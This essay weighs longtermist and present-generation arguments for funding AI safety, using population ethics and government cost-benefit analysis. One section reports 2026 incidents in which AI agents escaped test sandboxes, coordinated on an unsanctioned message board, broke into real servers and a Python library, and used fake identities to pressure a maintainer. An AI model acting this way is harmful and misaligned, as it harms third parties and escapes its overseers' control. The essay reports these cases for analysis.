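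Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to create a child who will only suffer. Asymmetric views explain why, but they don't let happy new lives make up for the suffering in miserable ones. On these views, extinction can therefore look like the better outcome even if almost everyone in the future would be glad to be alive.

None of this settles the matter, because the total view implies the repugnant conclusion. Bernard mentions critical-level views as an alternative, on which adding a life improves the world only if that life is better than some threshold. A vast future could still be astronomically valuable on these views, but it would be astronomically bad if most of its lives fell below the threshold.

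Someone unsure about the total view might give it a 10% chance of being right and divide the number of future lives by ten. This assumes that a life is worth the same under each theory, and there is no agreed way to make that comparison. It also means that whichever theory counts the most lives will nearly always determine what to do, even if it is probably false.

### If the machines have good lives

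Matthew Barnett, a critic of proposals to pause AI, accepts that the lives of future minds count. He points out that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, while AIs that replaced us might settle space. If they were conscious and lived well, their lives would matter as much as ours on the total view. Barnett says human extinction would be a devastating tragedy because eight billion people would die, but he denies that it would destroy all the value of the future. He therefore rejects the idea that even the smallest reduction in the risk justifies an immense sacrifice by people alive today, including the medical progress that a pause might delay.

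People who rely on Bostrom's largest figures can't easily reject the premise, because those figures consist mostly of digital minds. If such minds count when we estimate the stakes, they also count when we ask who might inherit the universe.

The main reply is that the AIs might not be conscious. This may be hard to determine because, as Bernard notes, systems trained on human data could do well on behavioural tests of consciousness whether or not they were conscious. The AIs could also be conscious but unhappy, or have worthless goals. For example, an AI trained to increase a chip factory's output might fill the galaxy with chip factories.

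Even modest doubts of this kind restore the astronomical stakes. If we expect a future run by AIs to be 90% as good as one run by people, a takeover would still mean losing the equivalent of 10²³ lives on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. Barnett's argument removes these stakes only if the two futures have almost exactly the same expected value.

But AIs could also do better than people, who might not fill space with good lives either. Birth rates are falling, and Bernard points out that humanity might disagree about whether to settle space or create digital minds. If AIs would do better, the total view implies that we should let them take over, and larger numbers strengthen that conclusion. Many people will see this as a reason to doubt the total view. An engineer who wants to prevent a takeover even if AIs would do better must have some other reason, such as the lives of the people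 it would kill.

### How much of the value falls in this century

In Thorstad's models, cutting the risk from 20% to 18% makes humanity two percentage points more likely to survive this century, which is worth 0.02v when only this century is counted. If the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, the total benefit is 200v, and this century accounts for a ten-thousandth of it. If the risk instead stays at 20% forever, the total benefit is 0.1v, and this century accounts for a fifth. Ana would then value the work only five times as highly as someone who ignored everything after the next hundred years. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how much a billion dollars of research can achieve.

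Thorstad says that some work on existential risk may be cost-effective enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and that his arguments do little to challenge such work. The size of the risk affects these benefits, although it doesn't matter in his simple model. Reducing the risk by a tenth would save 160 million of the eight billion people now alive in expectation if the risk is 20%, but only 16 million if it is 2%. The near-term case for AI safety work is therefore stronger for someone who thinks AI is more dangerous.

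Doubts about how dangerous AI is are a problem for both Ana and Ruth. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists regard AI as the leading existential risk this century, so challenges to the arguments for that risk may weaken longtermism and make work on poverty, health or climate change more attractive. Ana could still say that a small remaining risk matters because so many future lives depend on it, but Ruth's case would weaken in proportion to the risk.

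## What an AI catastrophe would cost people alive today

Ruth's case rests on what AI could do to people alive now. Part of it doesn't depend on forecasts, because AI systems did damage in 2026.

### Harm that has already happened

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, such as by running programs and searching files. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it ran them in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to have no internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those 198 tasks found a way onto the internet through a service that supplied them with software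 packages. They also used the service as a message board to share login credentials and divide up the work.

Over several days, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data while looking for answers to the test. Most of them already had the right answer, but they had read online that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing. The outside evidence is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for the research group Redwood Research. It also describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

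OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check 141,006 of its own test runs. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Each model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Each was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database of the company's records. Another uploaded a malicious program to a public library of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The third broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

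At first Anthropic mostly blamed the set-up. In a later review, it reported a fourth break-in, from January, and put more of the blame on the models, which tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Claude Mythos 5, the model that uploaded the booby-trapped program, also attacked a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that the model invented fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The attack failed. When Anthropic reran the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while the rates for three other models were between 0% and 13%.

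All of this harmed or threatened people alive now, so nobody needs a view about future generations to want less of it. The incidents justify work such as sealing off test machines, monitoring agents while they run and fixing training tasks that reward cheating. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running on these tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a month-long review in the spring found problems in over 10% of Anthropic's training environments. Anthropic put those environments back into use only after fixing them.

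But nobody died in these incidents, and human hackers already do the same kind of damage. The incidents are a reason to do some AI safety work, but they don't by themselves justify research on controlling systems far more capable than any human, or on detecting an AI that hides its real aims. Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight. A fifty-year halt would be far out of proportion to the harm from 15 compromised systems.

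The incidents can also be used as evidence about what comes next, and OpenAI calls the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". This argument assumes that similar faults will persist in more capable systems and do far more damage. Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed. In a simulated version of one of these exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. But a less frequent fault can still do more harm in a more powerful system. To justify work on future systems, Ruth needs an estimate of how likely a much larger disaster is.

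### Probability times population

If AI killed everyone, about eight billion people would die. Multiplying that number by the probability of this outcome gives the expected number of deaths. The last column of the table uses the figure for driving that Greaves and MacAskill cite, a one-in-a-million risk of death for every 500 miles.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | One person's risk | Driving with the same risk |
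|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 miles |
| 1% | 80 million | 1 in 100 | 5 million miles |
| 10% | 800 million | 1 in 10 | about 50 million miles |

Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for fifty years covers 500,000 miles. So even a 0.1% risk from AI would be about as dangerous to each of us as a lifetime of driving, and a 10% risk would be as dangerous as a hundred such lifetimes. Covid had killed about 15 million people by 2022, roughly twice the expected deaths from AI at 0.1% and less than a fifth of the expected deaths at 1%.

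For Ruth's daughter, a 0.1% chance that AI kills everyone is no different from any other one-in-a-thousand risk of dying. Adding up that risk over everyone alive gives eight million expected deaths.

The sum counts only people alive today, so someone who holds a person-affecting view can accept all of it. By the same arithmetic, a project that lowered the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Whether the project is worth funding depends on its cost and on what the same money could do elsewhere.

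### How likely people think it is

The best-known recent estimates of the risk come from individuals who volunteered them. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI systems with human values, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Financial Express, in *'AI could kill all humans'*, adds that this was his own view, not Anthropic's, and that he thinks the risk from today's models is low. He worries about future systems, which he says nobody yet has a plan to align.

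The same week, the BBC interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that a 10% chance within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it. Hinton seems to have been judging a figure already in the news, so his answer is weaker evidence than an independent estimate would be.

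Others give much higher odds. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares says he thinks the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. The report also quotes people who doubt the whole scenario. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that a scientific claim has to be one that evidence could disprove. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that an AI could easily make a virus capable of killing everyone, because biological parts have to come together in the right order and conditions, and one mistake can ruin the result.

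Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies to Xing that an AI much smarter than today's could trick a person into building and releasing the virus. He and Xing disagree about how far intelligence can make up for lacking hands and a laboratory. If Xing is right, extinction by this route is less likely, although there may be other routes. Khlaaf's objection applies to low estimates as well as high ones, because nobody can test a forecast of 0.1% in advance either. It is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, but it doesn't show that the risk is small enough to ignore.

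Surveys can reach people who wouldn't volunteer an estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for numerical predictions, and later checks how accurate they were. In late spring 2026 it asked about the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr published in Greek that September, treats these surveys as the best available attempt to forecast AI. It concludes that AI will probably not kill us all but that the odds are still worryingly high. The institute's method is better than collecting posts from social media. Still, a forecaster's record on events that happen every year may be weak evidence of how well they can predict one that has never happened.

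Surveys of attitudes are a weaker guide. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This suggests that concern has spread well beyond a few campaigners. But researchers could want to slow down because of job losses or cyberattacks, so their answers can't be turned into a probability of extinction.

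Ruth can allow for the disagreement by averaging. Suppose she gives Hubinger's 10% a one-in-ten chance of being about right, and otherwise assumes that the risk is close to zero. Her estimate is then 1%, or 80 million expected deaths. But she has no good way to choose one in ten over one in a hundred. Thorstad's complaint about the time of perils, that nobody has justified the 1%, could be made here too. Still, Ruth's conclusion depends less on extreme numbers than Ana's does. She counts only the eight billion people alive today, so a minute probability can't produce an enormous total.

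### Which catastrophes the estimates cover

Some estimates are for existential catastrophe, which people can survive, for instance under the permanent rule of an AI or a dictator. Multiplying those estimates by eight billion gives too many deaths. If the chance of existential catastrophe is 10%, and nearly everyone survives in half of those cases, the expected deaths are about 400 million, not 800 million. The cases people survive still matter to those alive today, who might spend the rest of their lives under such a regime, but that harm doesn't belong in a count of deaths.

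Estimates of extinction risk err in the other direction, because they leave out disasters with survivors. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* that extinction means killing everybody, including Australian farmers and the crews of nuclear submarines. He thinks there is a much stronger case that something could kill almost everyone. The difference matters a great deal to a longtermist, since survivors might rebuild, but Nanda says he doesn't care about it as much. A disaster that killed 99% of people would cause 7.92 billion deaths instead of eight billion. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore want estimates for disasters with survivors too, which makes the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 10% of the population useful. A 5% chance of a disaster that killed at least that many would mean at least 40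 million expected deaths, even if extinction were impossible.

### How people made this case in 2022

The argument from people alive today became prominent in 2022, in posts by writers close to effective altruism. Nanda's is the most explicit about which moral views the argument doesn't need. He was working full-time on AI safety, and described himself as highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and somewhat sympathetic to person-affecting views, but he didn't think this had any important implications for what he should do. He thought a 1% chance that AI causes human extinction within his lifetime was enough to justify treating it as a priority. For engineered pandemics, his threshold was 0.1%.

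His case for the 1% has several steps:

- Evolution produced general intelligence in the human brain, and engineers can probably do better.
- The result would be something like a second intelligent species, and gorillas now survive mainly because humans let them.
- It is notoriously hard to specify the right goal for such a system, and a system that can plan and understands the world may have reasons to seek power over people.
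- Human-level AI could plausibly arrive within his lifetime.

Nanda granted that none of this is certain, but he found it plausible enough to justify a 1% probability, and his own estimate was 10% to 20%. He thought newcomers should direct their scepticism at these claims instead of at population ethics.

His threshold shows that the problem is large, but not that anyone can solve it. Even a 10% chance of extinction would be no reason to fund AI safety research if none of the available research would lower the risk. Nanda acknowledged that someone could accept his argument and still reasonably think that poverty or factory farming was a bigger problem. So the 1% threshold may be enough to make AI safety one of several good causes, but not to show that it is the best one.

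Scott Alexander made a similar case soon afterwards. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, he wrote that if you are under about 50, unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know. The age comes from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, when someone who was 50 in 2022 would be 80. Alexander liked this framing partly because it directs objections to the most important issue, which is whether we really are likely to die soon. People who first have to accept the moral importance of the year 30,000 may never consider that question.

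In July 2022, a pseudonymous AI safety researcher, a 23-year-old man living in Britain, compared his risk of dying from AI by 2052 with his risk of dying from anything else. He used Cotra's forecast to put the chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive by then at roughly 47%. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report on the risk from power-seeking AI gave him a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if it did. Multiplying the two gives a 3.7% chance of death from AI. British mortality tables gave him a 5.3% chance of dying from any other cause over the same thirty years. AI therefore accounted for 41% of his 9% risk of dying young.

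The 41% applies only if he dies young, and on his own figures there was about a 91% chance that he wouldn't. The comparison leaves out the years after 2052, when heart disease or cancer would become much more likely to kill him. He also assumed that every existential catastrophe would kill him, although he might survive some of them. The 3.7% is the better figure, although that assumption inflates it too. It is still a large risk for a man in his twenties, nearly as large as his risk from all accidents and diseases together.

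He didn't claim that self-interest alone would justify his job, since one researcher can change the odds only slightly. If his whole career lowered the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, his own chance of survival would rise by one in 100,000. But across eight billion people, the same change would save an expected 80,000 lives. The near-term case therefore rests mostly on helping other people.

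### Why the date matters

A catastrophe in 2030 would kill people who are alive now, but one in 2150 would not unless medicine greatly extends human life, since even a baby born in 2026 would be 124 by then. For Ana the two are almost equally bad, because nearly all the future lives she cares about would be lost either way. Ruth's case gets weaker the further off the danger is, because fewer people alive today would live to face it.

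The later an extinction catastrophe came, the fewer of the people now alive it would kill. Suppose, as a simple model, that their number falls steadily from eight billion to zero over the next hundred years. A 10% risk of extinction today would mean 800 million expected deaths. If the same 10% were spread evenly over the century, an average of four billion of today's people would be alive when the catastrophe came, so the expected deaths among them would be 400 million. The expected loss in years of life would be about a third of what it would be if the whole risk came today, because the people still alive would be older and have less time left.

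The decline is slower if we also count people who will be born in the next few decades. Someone born in 2050 would be 50 in 2100, so she would still lose decades of life in a catastrophe that year. By 2150 she would be 100, and few people her age or older would still be alive.

Postponing a disaster also matters much more to Ruth than to Ana. Suppose a policy only delayed an otherwise certain extinction from 2030 to 2060. Ana would see nearly the same loss, because humanity would still end before settling space. But Ruth's children and most other people alive today would get thirty more years.

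Shorter AI timelines have strengthened the near-term case since 2022. The British researcher estimated a 3.7% risk from AI over thirty years, while Hubinger estimates more than 10% over ten. The researcher's 5.3% risk from other causes would be about 1.8% per decade if spread evenly, though the true figure for his thirties is probably lower because the risk of death rises with age. On Hubinger's estimate, AI would therefore be more than five times as likely to kill the researcher in the next ten years as everything else combined. The two estimates come from different people, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much any one forecaster's view has changed. The gap also partly reflects how dangerous Hubinger thinks the systems would be, not only how soon he expects them.

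Other statements also suggest that the expected dates have moved closer. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has said that researchers once thought in terms of decades or centuries, but that it "might be just in a few years". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the company's internal results had made him more confident that the current pace could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. Pachocki can see results that outsiders can't, but his employer benefits if people believe its technology is advancing quickly.

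William MacAskill thinks it is risky to rely on such forecasts. In a reply to Alexander, he agreed that the danger is enormously important even in the near term, and said that a sane world would handle it far better even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he worried that if AI progress slowed a lot and the near-term risk turned out to be low, people who had joined because they feared for their own lives might move on to something unrelated, while longtermists would look for the next best way to protect the future.

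If Ruth became convinced that dangerous AI was more than a century away, her children would no longer be a reason to keep testing models. She might reasonably move to malaria research, but Ana would probably stay.

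## Government cost-benefit analysis that counts only people alive today

Ruth can't pay for much AI safety research by herself, but her government can. It already spends money to slightly reduce its citizens' risk of death, and the standard way it decides how much to spend is cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what a policy is worth to the people it affects and compares the total with the cost. Several economists and philosophers have applied this method to AI and concluded that governments should spend far more on safety than they do, even if future generations count for nothing.

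### What a small risk is worth

The key quantity is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount people would pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. The VSL only describes how people trade money against small risks, not the price at which anyone would agree to be killed.

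Economists can ask people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or look at what people do, such as how much they spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms. American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that people earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation now uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million, up from $11.8 million for 2021.

### A $400 billion programme

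The most detailed application of this method to catastrophes is Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They name as precedents a 2004 book by the American judge Richard Posner, which discussed what society should pay to avoid catastrophes, and Seth Baum's 2015 argument that we don't need far-future benefits to justify doing more to prevent them. Shulman and Thornley consider what the US government should spend over ten years to prevent nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least five billion people.

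Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

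Their programme would pay for prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. It would take American missiles off hair-trigger alert. For AI, it would fund research on making powerful systems do what people intend, on understanding how neural networks work, and on rules for developers. They expect all this to cost less than $400 billion and to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit then follows in four steps:

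- Each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is $517 billion.

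So the programme is worth funding even if only Americans alive today count, though it returns only about $1.30 for every dollar spent.

Shulman and Thornley chose most of these inputs to count against their conclusion. They rounded the cost up from $320 billion, used the higher of two discount rates in federal guidance, and assumed that the government pays everything at the start and sees no benefit until the end. Their best guess is that the programme would cut the risk by 0.5 points, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. If the VSL is also $11.8 million and the discount rate 3%, the ratio is over 20. About a fifth of that benefit would go to people not yet born, so the ratio for people alive today is about 16.

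### The AI part alone

The benefits depend only on how much the programme cuts the risk, so the 17% estimate matters only for whether a cut of that size is believable. A cut of 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of the decade's risk if that risk is 1.85%, but would remove all of it if the risk were 0.1%. Ord's 10% for AI also includes catastrophes that people would survive.

Nobody has measured how much the programme would cut the risk, so Shulman and Thornley rely on judgement. They ask readers to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand, a cut of at least 0.1 percentage points. They call this a low bar, and it may be. With their cautious inputs, if the cut were only 0.07 points, the programme would cost more than it was worth to Americans alive today.

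Over 90% of the total goes to biosecurity, and AI gets at most $10 billion. Using the cautious inputs, the table shows how much each part would have to reduce the decade's risk to pay for itself.

| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years | Cut needed, in percentage points | Cut needed if only people alive today count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic measures from the 2023 federal budget | $176 billion | 0.027 | 0.034 |
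| Wastewater monitoring | $122 billion | 0.019 | 0.024 |
| Nuclear weapons | up to $10 billion | 0.0015 | 0.0019 |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion | 0.0015 | 0.0019 |
| Whole programme, with the cost rounded up | $400 billion | 0.062 | 0.077 |

The AI research is worth its cost if it has at least a one in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. On Ord's figures, the risk from AI is about 1% per decade, so the research would have to reduce that risk by about one part in 700. That seems easy to achieve. It would be much harder if the risk were only one in 10,000, because the research would then have to reduce it by about 15%.

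The biosecurity part has to achieve more, but the evidence for it is better. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad seem to happen about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than all the biosecurity measures would cost. That calculation relies on the record of past pandemics, and there is no similar record of AI disasters.

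Passing the cost-benefit test doesn't make the AI part the best use of a donor's money. Government spending can pass at up to $7 million per American life saved, while bednets save a life for about $4,000.

Commenting on a draft posted online, Toby Ord raised two objections to its arithmetic. The first was that cost-benefit analysis should test each extra dollar. If a package barely passes on average, many of the dollars in it probably fail, so he expected that a programme justified this way would have to be notably smaller. He also thought the argument fails in smaller countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and he estimated that its government uses a VSL about a fifth as high. The same programme would therefore be worth about a twenty-fifth as much to Britain, which would reduce even the ratio of 20 to 0.8.

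Thornley replied that each part would plausibly pass on less cautious inputs, and he added a paragraph to the chapter emphasising them. He suggested that smaller countries could share the cost, but Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when every country would gain. Ord is right about the extra dollars, but his point barely weakens the case for the AI part in the United States, because the first $10 billion has to achieve so little to pass.

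### Does the longtermist argument ask too much?

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments shouldn't base their policy on the value of future lives, because doing so would justify spending too much on tiny reductions in risk. On Greaves and MacAskill's most restrictive estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves a million lives in expectation. A government that valued those lives at $7 million each should be willing to pay $7 trillion for that cut, over a fifth of what the United States produces in a year.

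A government that reasoned like this might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on any technology with even a very small risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and train them to restart civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley think such a government would soon lose the support of most voters.

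Ord denied that longtermists must demand vast sacrifices from people today for the sake of future generations. He argued that we can think people matter equally wherever they were born without demanding such sacrifices from one country for the sake of others, and he saw no reason to treat people born at different times differently. His own proposal in *The Precipice* was modest. He suggested raising world spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, from under 0.001% of output, with perhaps 1% as a long-term target. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost a little over 0.1% of American output each year.

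He also disliked their phrase "democratically unacceptable". Voters might well reject an extreme policy, but he saw nothing undemocratic in politicians asking the public to care about more people, as abolitionist politicians did.

Thornley answered that their target was the best-known longtermist argument, which appeals to the enormous number of good lives to come. He accepted that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but he thought they gave governments little help in deciding how much a project must cut the risk, per billion dollars, to be worth funding. He didn't object to people speaking up for future generations, but he did object to governments going far beyond what their citizens are willing to pay.

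Ord seems right that someone can care about the far future and still limit what we owe it. In that case, though, the limit determines the budget, and the number of future lives hardly matters.

### How much risk would be left

Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the value of future lives. If it supported only a small part of the useful work, longtermists would have a strong reason to ask for more. The first of their two reasons for the claim is that the best projects for preventing extinction, including AI safety research, are also cheap ways to save people alive today, so both policies would fund them.

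The second is that extra spending achieves less and less, partly because projects overlap. In one of their examples, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and wastewater monitoring would halve the second. Either one alone would remove 0.5 percentage points, but once the monitoring is in place, safer laboratories would remove only another 0.25.

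This is plausible for pandemics, where many partial defences exist. For AI, it depends on what would make the technology safe. If a few billion dollars of research would solve most of the problem, both policies would pay for it and a longtermist's extra money would add little. If research can't solve it in time and only a long, expensive slowdown would help, the slowdown might fail a cost-benefit analysis, which would leave most of the risk in place. Shulman and Thornley give no estimate of how much AI risk would remain under either policy.

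### Refuges and five dollars a year

Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for projects that would do a lot for humanity's future and almost nothing for people alive today. Their main example is refuges, large shelters where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. A refuge would save very few people alive today, so it does badly in a cost-benefit analysis that counts only the present generation.

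A cost-benefit analysis can still justify spending on refuges if citizens are willing to pay for them. People pay to protect themselves, but they also pay to uphold moral commitments, and Shulman and Thornley call this second kind altruistic willingness to pay. US agencies have sometimes counted it. When the Department of Justice assessed a rule on wheelchair access, it noted that the benefits would justify the cost even if people who didn't use wheelchairs would pay only pennies each. By the same reasoning, if 330 million Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, the government should spend up to $1.65 billion a year on them. Shulman and Thornley think that would be enough to build extensive refuges.

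The $5 figure is an illustration, not a survey result. Longtermists can try to persuade people to raise it, but Shulman and Thornley want them to accept whatever sum results and not lobby privately for more. They fear that the public would otherwise suspect longtermists of wanting to impose heavy burdens and would exclude them from politics.

Ana might find this unsatisfying, since future people then count only as much as people alive today happen to care about them. Refuges are also a weaker defence against AI than against disease, because an AI that had taken over the world could presumably search for the people inside.

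### What share of the economy?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much a whole society should spend on AI safety. He had earlier studied whether to develop AI at all, but this paper assumes that someone will develop it.

In his model, people face ten years of danger, and at the end AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Until then they divide their income between consumption and safety. Spending lowers the chance of extinction, but each further dollar lowers it by less. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies this equation:

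s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × extinction risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term is the value of a life in years of consumption, which is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the formula implies that people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

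Jones's full calculation gives much larger shares. It assumes a 1% risk and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The table gives the results from the March 2025 version of his paper.

| Assumptions | Best share of GDP, each year for ten years |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with no concern for future generations | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
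| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Baseline, plus one future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Because these inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% without concern for future generations and 18.4% with one generation included. In a third of the simulations that left out future generations, the best amount was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending hardly reduced it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, notes that even 1% of American GDP is over $310 billion a year.

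However, the shares look too high on Jones's own figures. He says avoiding the whole 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, and in his baseline it reduces the risk by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The model seems to include ten years of spending in the risk reduction but only one year of lost consumption in the cost.

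Counting all ten years has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. The best share of GDP to spend is then zero for a 1% risk, and only a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3%. The simulation averages would fall too. If people also care about one future generation, the best share for a 1% risk is about 2.6%. So on these assumptions, whether to spend anything can depend on whether people care about one more generation.

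That result depends on Jones's low estimate of how much spending reduces the risk. In his baseline, spending a year's GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect $400 billion to lower it by 0.1 percentage points, about thirty times as much per dollar, but neither estimate is based on measurement.

Jones's more modest claim, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified, can be checked without the model. Over ten years, it would cost each American about $8,500. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is a fair price for cutting each person's risk of death by about 0.09 percentage points. If the risk is 5%, the lower of the two median estimates he cites from a survey of AI researchers, cutting it by a fiftieth would be enough to justify the spending. If the risk is 1%, the spending would have to cut it by about a twelfth. The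 claim is therefore reasonable for someone who accepts the researchers' estimates and thinks the field could use that much money well.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach an even higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They estimate that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to make a good outcome certain, even on the very low risk estimates they associate with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They call the present underinvestment "colossal". But no programme on offer could make a good outcome certain, so their figure is an upper limit on what would be worth spending on safety.

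### Why self-interest still leaves safety short of money

Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, their programme would cost each American about $1,200 and give each about $2,000 worth of extra safety. Yet no American has a selfish reason to contribute $1,200 voluntarily. One person's payment would fund one part in 330 million of the programme and buy them less than a thousandth of a cent's worth of extra safety. If everyone else paid, that person would be almost exactly as safe without contributing.

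Economists call something like this a public good, because nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's safety doesn't reduce anyone else's. People who act only for themselves buy too little of such goods, which is one reason governments pay for armies and flood defences out of taxes.

Governments face the same problem, because one country's spending on prevention mostly benefits other countries. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an American programme would mostly save foreign lives. Shulman and Thornley describe a project that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it would cost the United States more than it was worth. A group of countries could all gain by sharing the cost, but each would still prefer the others to pay. Politicians also gain little from preventing a disaster that most voters don't expect.

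AI companies may have even less reason to pay for safety. A company that releases a powerful system early keeps much of the profit if things go well, while the whole world shares the loss if they don't. In Gilson's article, Jones compares their race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side makes a sensible choice for itself but all end up worse off. Each company reasons that the others will race whatever it does, and that it may be more careful than they are. The company that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead.

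Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. The research also needs computing power, which a company could free up by serving its customers less or by doing less work on stronger models. Gan (2026) compares these options in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In Gan's main scenario, reducing current service harms customers less overall, because slowing the work on stronger models would delay the better service those models would bring. The opposite is true for a company that puts most of its computing power into research, as one leading company's 2026 accounts suggest it does.

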